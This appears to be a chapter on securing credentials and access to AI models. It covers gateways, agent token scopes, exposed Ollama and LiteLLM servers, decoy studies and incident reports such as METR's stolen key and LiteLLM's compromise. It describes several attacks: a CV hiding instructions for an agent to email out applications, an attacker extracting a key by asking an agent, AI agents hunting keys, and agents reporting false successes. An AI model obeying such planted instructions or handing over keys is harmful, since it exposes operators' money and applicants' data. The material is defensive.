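In step 1, the software must prove its identity. If it uses a stored password, the employer still has a secret to protect. Workload identity removes the stored password by relying on the cloud platform, which already has a record of which program it started on which machine. The platform gives the running program a short-lived signed statement of its identity, and the program exchanges this for an access token. The source code and configuration files then contain no login secret for an attacker to steal.

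An attacker can still steal the statement from the running program. On many cloud platforms, a program gets its credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. In server-side request forgery, the attacker tricks the program into fetching that address and returning the reply. The decoy studies below found attackers trying this against AI systems, so the program should never fetch an address merely because a caller supplied it.

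### Limiting an authenticated caller

Authorization determines how much a thief can do with a credential that works. Suppose the employer has 10,000 applications for 40 vacancies. Under role-based access, anyone with the role "recruiter" may open all of them. An attribute-based rule could be:

allow if role = recruiter and recruiter's vacancy = application's vacancy and vacancy is open

If a thief takes over one recruiter's account, the role-based rule exposes 10,000 applications, while the attribute-based rule exposes about 250. The second rule requires accurate records of who is working on which vacancy, a common reason organisations settle for roles.

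Rate limits restrict how fast an account can send requests. A common design gives each account a store of B permits, adds r permits per second up to that maximum and uses up one per request. In t seconds, the account can send at most

B + r · t

requests. With 100 permits and one more per second, that is 86,500 requests in a day. At 1p each, a thief could spend £865 a day without ever breaking the limit. A spending cap of £50 a day would stop the thief after 5,000 requests, though it would also lock out the customer for the rest of the day.

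Caps and limits work poorly against someone with many keys. If extracting a model's behaviour takes ten million queries, an attacker limited to one request per second per key needs 116 days with one key, but just over one day with 100. Caps and limits also don't protect confidentiality, since a thief may need only one request to read a sensitive document.

The operator can also limit what each answer contains, which leaves less for an attacker to collect. Recruiting software, for example, needs a score and perhaps a few reasons, but not the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the results of every tool call.

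### Gateways that hold many keys

Companies that use several models often put a gateway such as LiteLLM, an open-source program, in front of them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a gateway authenticates the caller, picks a provider account and forwards the request. The company's programs need only a gateway key, and the company can manage billing and quotas in one place.

This improves security in one respect, because dozens of programs no longer need their own copies of the providers' keys. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets all those keys at once. The gateway also has access to every prompt and answer, including any passwords they contain. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that a malicious operator could even change an answer, for example by replacing a software package's name in an install command with that of a malicious lookalike. It proposes running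 the gateway in a sealed part of the processor, which the caller's software verifies before sending anything.

### One request through a well-designed chain

The table follows a request to score one CV. The settings are invented.

| Point in the chain | What the operator does | What a thief gains there |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's login | Requires a second factor and ends the session each evening | That recruiter's vacancies until the evening |
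| Recruiting software | Uses workload identity and stores no key | Nothing from the code; control of the running program allows requests in its name |
| Access token | Limits it to scoring CVs for one vacancy for 15 minutes | At most 15 minutes of scoring for that vacancy |
| Gateway | Checks the token, attributes and limits on every request | All text that passes through, and use of the provider's key |
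| Provider's key | Keeps it in a vault; the provider accepts it only from the gateway's address, up to £50 a day | Nothing from elsewhere on the internet |
| Answer | Returns a score and short reasons | One applicant's assessment |
| Log | Records callers and times, but no tokens or CVs | A list of who called and when |

If the employer used a single static key with no limits, a thief at almost any of these points could use the model at the employer's expense until the key stopped working. The better design keeps most thefts small or brief. The gateway is the exception, so an employer with limited time should secure it first.

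The log in the table leaves out the CVs. The employer would need them to investigate a complaint or repeat a decision later, so it would have to store them somewhere else with stricter access.

### When the caller is an agent

An agent complicates authentication because it acts for someone else. If the agent has its own powerful account, a junior recruiter could ask it for files that the recruiter may not open. If it borrows the recruiter's login, the log can't distinguish what the recruiter did from what the agent did. A better token names both, and the system allows only what all of the relevant limits permit:

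allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ scope of the task

Suppose the recruiter is allowed to read, score and reject applications, and to send email. The agent is allowed to do all of these except reject applications, and its task is to read and score them. The agent can then only read and score applications.

This restriction matters most when the agent receives malicious instructions. For example, a CV might contain hidden instructions to email every application to an outside address. The agent would pass authentication because it is genuine and its token is valid, but the email tool would reject the request because the token's scope does not include sending email. The restriction would not stop hidden instructions to give the CV a high score, because the agent is authorized to give scores.

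Agents also create new places for secrets to leak. In an ordinary application, a few trusted processes handle the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent adds a lasting conversation, retrieved documents, execution records and messages to other agents, and that users commonly paste keys into the chat. It tests a design with a vault between the model and the outside service, so the model can request an action without having the key. This protects the key from anyone who manipulates the model, but they may still be able to make the agent request a harmful action, so the vault also needs rules about which actions to carry out.

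Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software and data. For tools that an agent reaches over the web, its specification builds on OAuth:

1. The agent's software contacts the tool's server without a token. The server refuses and says which authorization server to use.
2. The user logs in there and approves the permissions that the software requests.
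3. The software receives a token whose audience is that particular tool.
4. The tool's server checks the token on every request and rejects tokens meant for other services.
5. If the tool has to call another service, it gets a separate token and does not pass on the one it received.

Steps 4 and 5 stop a malicious or compromised tool from reusing a token elsewhere. For example, a calendar tool can't use the token it received to open the personnel files. But the specification makes authorization optional, and programs that run on the user's machine normally get their credentials from local settings.

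These checks can also be faulty. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP gateway. When the gateway failed to validate a token, it treated the caller as a user with no restrictions instead of rejecting the request, so even the single letter "x" worked as a token. Attackers sent such one-letter tokens to Wiz's decoy servers. An operator can test for this kind of fault in a minute by sending a few requests with nonsense tokens and checking that each is rejected.

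### How many model servers are open

Some operators have no authentication. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models on a user's own computer, has no built-in login. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

The widely quoted figure of 175,000 open Ollama servers comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, but far fewer were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations.

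A running total can grow large even if the number of open servers stays the same. If 20,000 servers are open on any given day and 500 of them are replaced by new ones each day, a scanner will have counted 166,000 after 293 days. Home connections may also change address, so a scanner could count one computer several times.

Other counts are consistent with this. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a running total of 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days and a count of nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Roughly 20,000 long-lived open servers is therefore a better-supported estimate than 175,000, at least for how many an attacker could use on a typical day.

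Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's scans advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. A stranger who finds an open model can use the owner's computing power for free, and if the model has tools, may also reach the owner's files. The scans recorded only what each server advertised, so the proportion that could give access to valuable data is unknown.

### Gateways with the example key

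A server that requires a key can also be open to everyone if the key is publicly known. LiteLLM's documentation used "sk-1234" as an example administrator key, and some operators never changed it. In a scan by Wiz, 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways (9.6%) accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Those gateways exposed their providers' keys, and in tests Wiz could also obtain cloud permissions.

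The scan shows less about the other 2,780 gateways, which rejected one well-known key but may have had another weak key or a flaw like the one that accepted "x". The figure also doesn't apply to LiteLLM users in general, because the scan could only find gateways on the public internet, and careful operators are more likely to keep theirs off it.

### What visitors do at a decoy server

To find out who tries to use open servers, Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. None ran a real model. In each place, one decoy gave fixed replies, and the other could remember earlier requests, do simple sums and repeat words. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day.

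| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which models or software version the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Use a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Even the requests to use a model were mostly tests. More than half contained simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 7 by 8, presumably to check that a working model would answer. Only 19 asked for plainly harmful content, such as a recipe for an illegal drug. Another 172 told the model to pretend to be a particular, more capable one. The senders may have planned to sell access under the better model's name, but the decoys provided no way to confirm this.

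A few requests were clear attacks. Some visitors tried to read stored cloud passwords by giving a file path where the server expected a model's name. Others tried to reach the metadata service described earlier, or to install software that mines cryptocurrency. A few created models with hidden instructions that included a request for users to donate bitcoin.

The total number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic, while the median visitor sent two or three. Some visitors were legitimate researchers and search engines. The cloud decoys also received over three times as many requests as the university ones, so an operator can't use the figure of 870 requests a day to predict traffic to its own server.

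Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* shows even more clearly that many requests can come from few attackers. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, Zenity Labs captured 2,721 suspicious requests from 21 addresses. Of these, 2,704 targeted LiteLLM's connection test, which lets an administrator check that a model's settings work. The sender supplied the address of a server to contact, hoping that the gateway would send its stored key there. These requests all imitated the same web browser, and a typical address sent exactly 159 in a single day and then no more. Zenity Labs attributes them to one automated tool, so they may all come from a single attacker.

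### From open server to resale

The simple test questions may be a way to check servers before selling access to them. In January 2026, the security company Pillar Security described an operation that found open model servers and sold access to them. According to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*, bots scanned the internet for open servers, and within two to eight hours a second service tested which models each server had and how good the answers were. A marketplace then offered access to more than 30 models and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

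Pillar counted over 35,000 attack sessions at an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of observation. The targets included Ollama servers without a login, test systems with public addresses and customer chatbots without rate limits. This rate can't be compared with the one from Elzer and colleagues' decoys, because Pillar counted sessions and they counted requests. Pillar's argument that the steady volume points to systematic targeting is reasonable, but a few automated scanners would also produce steady traffic.

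The delay of two to eight hours can help in choosing how long a token should last. If thieves who collect credentials work at a similar pace, a 15-minute token will usually expire before anyone tests it. They could still use a static key or an open server.

Pillar also says that rate limits, usage caps and behaviour monitoring can deter opportunistic attackers, because they prefer the easiest targets. That is plausible, but SecurityWeek does not compare servers with and without limits. These attackers might also move on to another server, which would help the first server's operator without reducing total abuse.

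### Agents that hunt for keys

In autumn 2026, Amazon got an unusually detailed view of key theft from MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys, some of which posed as model APIs. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported the results in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but criminals have used it since at least August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some cases, ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

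ARTEX has no model of its own, so it must send its prompts to an outside one. From 3 October to 5 November, some attackers' agents used Amazon's decoys as their outside model. An ordinary decoy records only what an attacker does to it, but an agent usually sends its instructions and notes with every prompt, so Moses and his colleagues received those from campaigns under way against other organisations.

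Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) details Amazon's report. One campaign looked for exposed gateways and chat programs, including LiteLLM, Dify and Open WebUI, and took the providers' keys stored in them. The agents graded each find as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a key that made a successful call, or level 3 for a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend. Working keys went into a shared pool, which gave the agents access to the models they used to look for more keys.

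The agents mostly used simple methods. They looked for unfinished installations, management pages without a login, default passwords, and keys left in web page code. They also exploited a few known software flaws and again used server-side request forgery against the cloud metadata service. An operator whose management page was open to everyone needed to change the default password, which workload identity would not have fixed.

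Hundreds of targets appear in the campaign's records, but the number of successful thefts may be lower. The agents wrote the notes themselves, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened, as Advani found with customer-service agents. Amazon also saw only attackers who mistook its decoys for usable models, and more careful attackers might work differently.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on a criminal forum, that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer pastes in the keys, chooses targets and sets a budget, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. A low spending cap would limit both the owner's bill and the number of scans.

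### How long leaked keys keep working

The best current measurement of leaked keys is *Keys on Doormats* (2026), for which Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched the code that about ten million popular websites send to visitors' browsers. They tested each apparent credential for one of 14 services with a harmless call to that service. In data from September 2025, they found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 (17%) were valid.

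The other 83% were mostly real keys that someone had already cancelled or replaced. This is encouraging, but 17% is not the chance that a leaked key still works, because the sample includes only keys that were still on a website's landing page. An owner who notices a leak probably deletes the key from the page as well as cancelling it. Demir and colleagues also didn't search for keys on inner pages or in chat logs.

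Across all 14 services, the valid credentials had been public for an average of 12 months, and some for five years. A search on a single date tends to overstate the typical duration, because it is much more likely to catch a key that stays up for two years than one that stays up for two days. Still, a thief who searched on the same date would have found the same keys. The agents in Amazon's report treated keys public for more than 30 days as having little value, presumably because they expected most of them to be exhausted or no longer working.

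Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners and checked the credentials every day for two weeks, and again after about six months.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials still valid | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

(The totals differ at the start probably because some services blocked the researchers' validity checks.)

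The owners removed half of the credentials from their websites within two weeks but cancelled only about a quarter. After six months, 56% still worked. Removing a key from a page does little once others have copied it, and archives may keep the old page. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM's developers made this mistake in May 2026, when they deleted an exposed file but left the key in it active. The number of credentials on websites later rose again, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental re-exposure. If a build process inserts a key automatically, the key will return after someone deletes it from a page.

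Providers can respond to exposed keys without waiting for the owner. AWS quarantines them and alerts the customer. After two weeks, owners had cancelled 55% of the exposed AWS credentials, the highest share of any service, but only one Telegram credential. AWS's alerts may partly explain its higher share, but its customers may also be better organised.

The damage from a leaked credential depends heavily on its permissions. Demir and colleagues checked what each of 119 valid GitHub tokens could access. Some gave access to no code repositories, and one gave access to 3,496. All had leaked in the same way, so the difference came entirely from what each token was authorized to access.

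### Measuring what a control prevents

None of these scans or decoy studies measures how much harm a control prevents. If 294 gateways accepted the example key, changing it would stop attackers from getting in with that key, but nobody knows how many thefts that would prevent, because attackers might find another weakness in the same gateways or target different ones.

Researchers could better estimate how much a control protects by assigning it at random. They might set up 200 decoy gateways, give half of them the example key and the other half a random key, and place a traceable provider key inside each. The difference between the two groups in how many provider keys were later used would measure the protection a random key adds. The result would apply only to attackers who fall for decoys.

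The evidence is much better for people's accounts. In 2023, Microsoft researchers studied business accounts with suspicious activity, comparing those that used multifactor authentication with those that didn't. They estimated that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of a takeover by 99.2% overall, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Owners who used it may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference, but an effect this large is unlikely to come from that alone.

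These multifactor authentication figures are not evidence that API keys are secure. Multifactor authentication works because a thief who has the password still lacks the owner's phone or security device, but a static API key normally has no second factor. The program that uses the key may send thousands of requests overnight, with nobody there to approve them on a phone. Even if a company requires a second factor from every employee who logs in to create a key, the finished key works without any login. The leaked-password figure applies least to API keys, because a leaked key is usually enough on its own to gain access.

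The nearest equivalent for software is to tie each token to a private key that never leaves the machine, ideally stored in a security chip. The program signs every request with that key, and the server rejects any token that arrives without the right signature. A thief would then need the machine as well as the token. Model providers, who alone have the necessary records, could estimate the benefit as Microsoft did, by comparing abuse rates on accounts that use this method and on accounts that rely on static keys.

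## Incident reports: stolen keys and compromised suppliers

Several organisations have described in detail how attackers stole their keys or their customers' prompts. Useful questions about each case are what was exposed, which control failed, how someone noticed, how long the theft lasted and what it cost.

Most of the cases involve stolen access to paid models, a practice often called LLMjacking. The cloud security company Sysdig dates it to May 2024 and says an underground market has since developed around it.

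### Three weeks on METR's account

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through a web application written largely by AI. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled this check, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the agents. The server also held a key for METR's general account, which gives access to publicly available models.

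METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it, and installed a login key on the server to return later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR did not lose that money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

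The theft lasted so long partly because METR had no bill to check and could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. Its staff regularly ran large evaluations and were used to seeing odd error messages about rate limits, many of which did not reflect heavy use. The internal usage dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting those limits. METR found the compromised server only after its staff realised that a large rise in usage was not part of any evaluation.

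One control did work. METR gives keys for unreleased models, and for models without the usual safeguards, only to researchers who need them. The researcher had none of these keys, so the thief could use only models that are available to any paying customer.

METR has since added spending alerts where possible, made its credentials expire sooner and started monitoring keys for unusual use. It also now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public.

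### Spending rate and time to detection

The cost of a stolen key is roughly

loss = spending per day × days until someone stops it

The METR theft cost $600,000 over 21 days, or about $28,600 a day. The table shows what it would have cost with a daily cap or faster detection, assuming the thief spent at a constant rate or up to the cap.

| Daily cap | Stopped after 21 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
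|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $200,000 | $28,600 |
| $5,000 | $105,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $10,500 | $3,500 | $500 |

Acting on an alert within a day, even without a cap, would have saved more than a $5,000 cap that nobody was watching. Doing both would have limited the loss to $5,000.

However, a low daily spending cap is impractical for an organisation like METR. If evaluating a new model costs $60,000, a cap of $5,000 a day would stretch a weekend's work over 12 days. A cap high enough for the evaluation would have let the thief spend freely.

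Monitoring is also harder when legitimate use is heavy. As an invented example, suppose METR normally spends an average of $40,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The thief's extra $28,600 gives a z of about 1.4, well below the usual alert level of 3. The cumulative sum described earlier, with the same settings, would rise by about 0.9 a day and raise an alarm on the sixth day, after a loss of about $172,000. But a busy week of evaluations could raise the same alarm, so whoever receives it needs to know what work is planned.

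A better solution is to give each project its own key and spending cap. The researcher's agents might have needed $200 a day, and a key with that limit would have kept charges to at most $4,200 over three weeks. The organisation could raise the cap on an evaluation key for a few days. If a provider does not offer caps, the organisation can keep the provider's key behind its own gateway and set limits there, although this makes the gateway a more valuable target.

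A small user can easily set a low spending cap. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a team whose bill for Google's Gemini models rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours. That is about $41,000 a day, faster than the thief spent METR's credits. The team normally spent about $6 a day, so a cap of $50 a day would have left plenty of room for normal use and limited the loss to about $100. The team was still trying to find out how its key had leaked.

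### Losses of nearly $1 million

Two teams that investigate break-ins for clients have reported larger losses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, is based on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Mandiant as saying that some victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

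At $100,000 a day, a thief spends about $4,200 an hour. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours, the delay costs $250,000. At this speed, an alert is a poor substitute for an automatic spending cap.

Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled similar cases. In some, attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft.

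This is much faster than the two to eight hours in Pillar Security's account of a resale operation. A token that lasts 15 minutes might therefore still be valid when a thief first uses it, but its short lifetime would cut the loss considerably. At $100,000 a day, 15 minutes of use costs about $1,000.

In several of Google's cases, attackers used stolen cloud credentials to switch on an AI service the victim had never used, then ran up bills on it, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Such an organisation would probably have no spending cap for models and nobody watching their use. But it could detect the theft very easily, because it makes no legitimate requests to models, so almost any request would be a sign of trouble. Google advises organisations to treat unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident.

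### How resale works

Google calls the resale services that receive stolen keys "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 calls them "transfer stations". These services are gateways that hold keys for many providers, like the gateways that companies run for their own staff.

1. One group of criminals steals a key, or a cloud account that can create keys.
2. The operator of the resale service adds it to a pool.
3. Customers pay the operator, often anonymously, and send their prompts to the gateway.
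4. The gateway picks a working key, forwards the prompt and returns the answer.
5. The provider charges the owner of the key.

Google links one loss of almost $1 million to a service that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month. At that price, an operator who paid for the usage would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover it. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, identifies the service as Jet Night and notes that Google believes, but has not established, that it runs on stolen keys.

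Unit 42 says many customers are just developers looking for cheap access. They also take risks, because the operator can read their prompts or secretly route them to a weaker model.

Attackers have also found ways around the controls meant to limit them. One group tested stolen keys with requests for only one token of text, and the victim's detection tools did not detect them. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much each had cost. A spending cap on each account would not stop this, so the organisation also needs a cap on its total spending.

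Unit 42 says that attackers with a stolen privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts and logs. The people and programs that use models should therefore not have permission to change the spending cap.

Providers can help by limiting how fast a customer's account can send requests. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker had a long-term key for a cloud account that was initially blocked from using models. The attacker gained more permissions and completed the steps to enable them. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until a rate limit restricted further use. At that pace, the account would have sent 144 million requests in a day without the limit.

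Many of those requests seemed to come from a resale service's customers. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions, so each one could have looked like ordinary work. The combination of speed, number and variety revealed the attack. A simple count of requests would catch this, but a guard model that reads one request at a time would miss it.

Palo Alto Networks and Google have commercial reasons to emphasise large losses. Unit 42's page ends by describing several Palo Alto Networks products, including an AI gateway, and Google sells Mandiant's services. Neither company names the victims, so outsiders can't check the bills or tell whether the two reports describe any of the same incidents. But METR does not sell security products, and its account makes losses of this size more believable.

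### LiteLLM's unrevoked key

The October 2026 compromise of the LiteLLM gateway began with the leaked key mentioned in the previous section. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM employees Jensen and Wang (2026) explain how that key led to an attack on the gateway's users.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file with the master key to an internal agent tool appears in a public code repository. Staff quickly overwrite the file and note that its keys need revoking, but nobody revokes this one. |
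| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a token that gives owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. |
| 10–21 October | The attacker steals the tokens of two engineers and searches internal systems for more, mainly for keys to model providers. |
| 21 October, 11:40 | The attacker publishes a malicious version of LiteLLM through the official release system. |
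| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it. |
| 13:23 | They freeze the release on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. |
| 14:20 | They remove the last malicious copies, which were in container registries. |

The key stayed valid for 136 days between the leak and the break-in. The attacker was then inside LiteLLM's systems for 11 days before publishing anything. Staff removed the malicious version less than three hours after it became public.

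Several other controls failed after the missed revocation. The agent tool only needed to propose code changes, but its token belonged to the owner of the GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. Multifactor authentication did not help, because the owner had passed that check before GitHub issued the token.

LiteLLM also normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Approval by a second person is a weak safeguard if a single stolen account can switch it off, and Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed even the stricter rule.

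The malicious version was designed to collect more keys. KIberblick's German report *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the model providers' keys in the gateway's own database among the malware's targets. The malware ran every time a Python program started on the computer, even if that program did not use LiteLLM.

Martin, citing an analysis by Wiz, reports that about four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing which models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably much lower because automated systems often download the same package many times. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the total cost is unknown.

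This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, other malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An employer that used LiteLLM in its screening system might have had to replace all its keys twice in eight months through no fault of its own.

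### Replacing a key in practice

Revoking a key cancels it, and rotating a key replaces it with a new one. For a planned rotation, an operator can avoid an interruption by working in this order:

1. Create a new key with the same permissions or fewer.
2. Switch every program to the new key.
3. Check the logs until no program is using the old one.
4. Cancel the old key.
5. Send a request with the old key and confirm that the server rejects it.

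After a leak, step 4 usually has to come first, even if some programs stop working for an hour. The thief spent METR's credits at a rate of about $1,200 an hour, and a thief could do far more damage with a key that also opens confidential records.

Step 5 takes a few seconds and would have revealed LiteLLM's mistake in May. The staff had already done the difficult part by spotting the leak and listing the keys to revoke, but one more request would have shown them that a key on the list still worked.

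Routine rotation can limit the damage from a missed or forgotten leak. If LiteLLM had replaced its keys every 90 days, the leaked key would have stopped working by 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Rotation alone would not have helped METR much, because the attacker could log in to the server and would have found the new key there. METR had to shut down the server as well as replace its credentials.

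Revoking keys takes much more work once an attacker has used one key to collect others. In October, LiteLLM removed every member except one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It also told users who had installed the malicious version to replace every password and key that the affected computer could reach.

### Prompts stolen from hosting companies

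A customer can protect its own keys and still lose its data through a supplier. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, which run the models. In November 2026, the security company Dragos announced that attackers had been copying prompts inside at least three hosting companies, and that none of the three had known until Dragos told them. The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

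Between July and November, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and, as bait, a unique set of fake Amazon keys tied to an empty account. If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read and which company had received it.

In late October, they sent a couple of hundred of these keys to one hosting company over a few short periods. An attacker stole every request, including some that the company had rejected before any model processed them, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. In some cases the attacker tested the keys within hours, then looked for stored files and secrets and tried to create new keys for Amazon's model service. On 1 November, the attacker used ARTEX, the AI break-in tool that Amazon saw in its own decoys, to check that the keys still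 worked.

Some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, under which a company promises not to keep prompts after processing them. The setting does not protect against someone who copies prompts as they come in.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosting companies and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It also notified customers who might have been affected. The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the companies it dropped, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos did not name the breached companies either, so they may not be the same three.

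Nobody has estimated the financial cost of these thefts. The spending formula does not apply because the attacker stole the contents of prompts rather than model usage. If an employer's screening requests passed through one of these companies, the attacker would have complete CVs, and cancelling a key would not recover them.

### What planted keys can detect

Planting a fake key in a prompt is an unusually precise way to detect theft. Nearly every alarm is real, because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with a fake key from someone else's prompt. The method's recall is unknown, because a thief who reads the prompts without trying the keys never triggers an alarm.

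An employer could use the same method by adding a fake key to an invented CV and sending it through its normal system. One such CV is enough if an attacker copies every request, but if the attacker copies only 1% of requests, the employer must send about 300 for a 95% chance that the attacker copies at least one. The alarm goes off only if the attacker tries the key.

Web links are less reliable evidence because software may open them automatically. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked as zero-retention or not for data collection.

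*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese account of the events, summarises a statement by the AI company MiniMax in response to OpenRouter's announcement. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, even for requests marked as zero-retention. It said it had switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

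By MiniMax's own account, a security monitor violated a privacy commitment to customers. An operator that offers zero retention therefore has to apply it to its monitors and their logs as well as to the model.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secrets they had sent to some of those models as leaked and to revoke them. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping passwords and keys out of prompts, and they can ask which companies will handle their requests. Dragos found one service that had been forwarding some of its traffic, without telling customers, to a marketplace whose sellers logged the prompts.

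### Valid keys in the hands of unwelcome customers

In the thefts above, someone used another person's key. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes callers who had valid keys for accounts they had opened themselves under false pretences.

Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the laboratories wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibit this use of Claude's answers, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

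These accounts all passed authentication because each caller held a key that Anthropic had issued. Keeping them out would have required an identity check at registration.

Limits on individual accounts would not have helped much either. Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or 11 a day if spread over two months, which is less than many ordinary customers send. Comparing each account with its own history would also fail if the account had been fraudulent from the start, because the monitor would treat the fraud as normal.

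Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods or sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the laboratories' requests among those of unrelated customers.

An invented example shows why grouping accounts helps. Suppose 300 accounts each send 400 requests a day, including 40 versions of the same prompt asking for expert data analysis. In any one account, 90% of the traffic is varied and the repeated prompt is harmless. Across the group, however, the monitor would count 12,000 near-copies a day. It might also find that the accounts share a few payment cards.

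Identity checks and usage monitoring make up for each other's weaknesses. Monitoring can identify a fraudulent account, but Anthropic found that a new one took its place after each ban. At invented prices, 24,000 accounts would cost $48,000 if each required only a $2 phone number, but $4.8 million if each required a registered company that cost $200 to set up. Stricter checks would also delay honest customers, so a provider might ask for more proof of identity only when a customer requests higher limits or special terms.

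Identity checks can't detect a thief who uses a verified customer's key, as happened to METR. Only a change in how the account was used could reveal the theft.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most often. It also built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has not published figures on whether these measures reduced the fraud.

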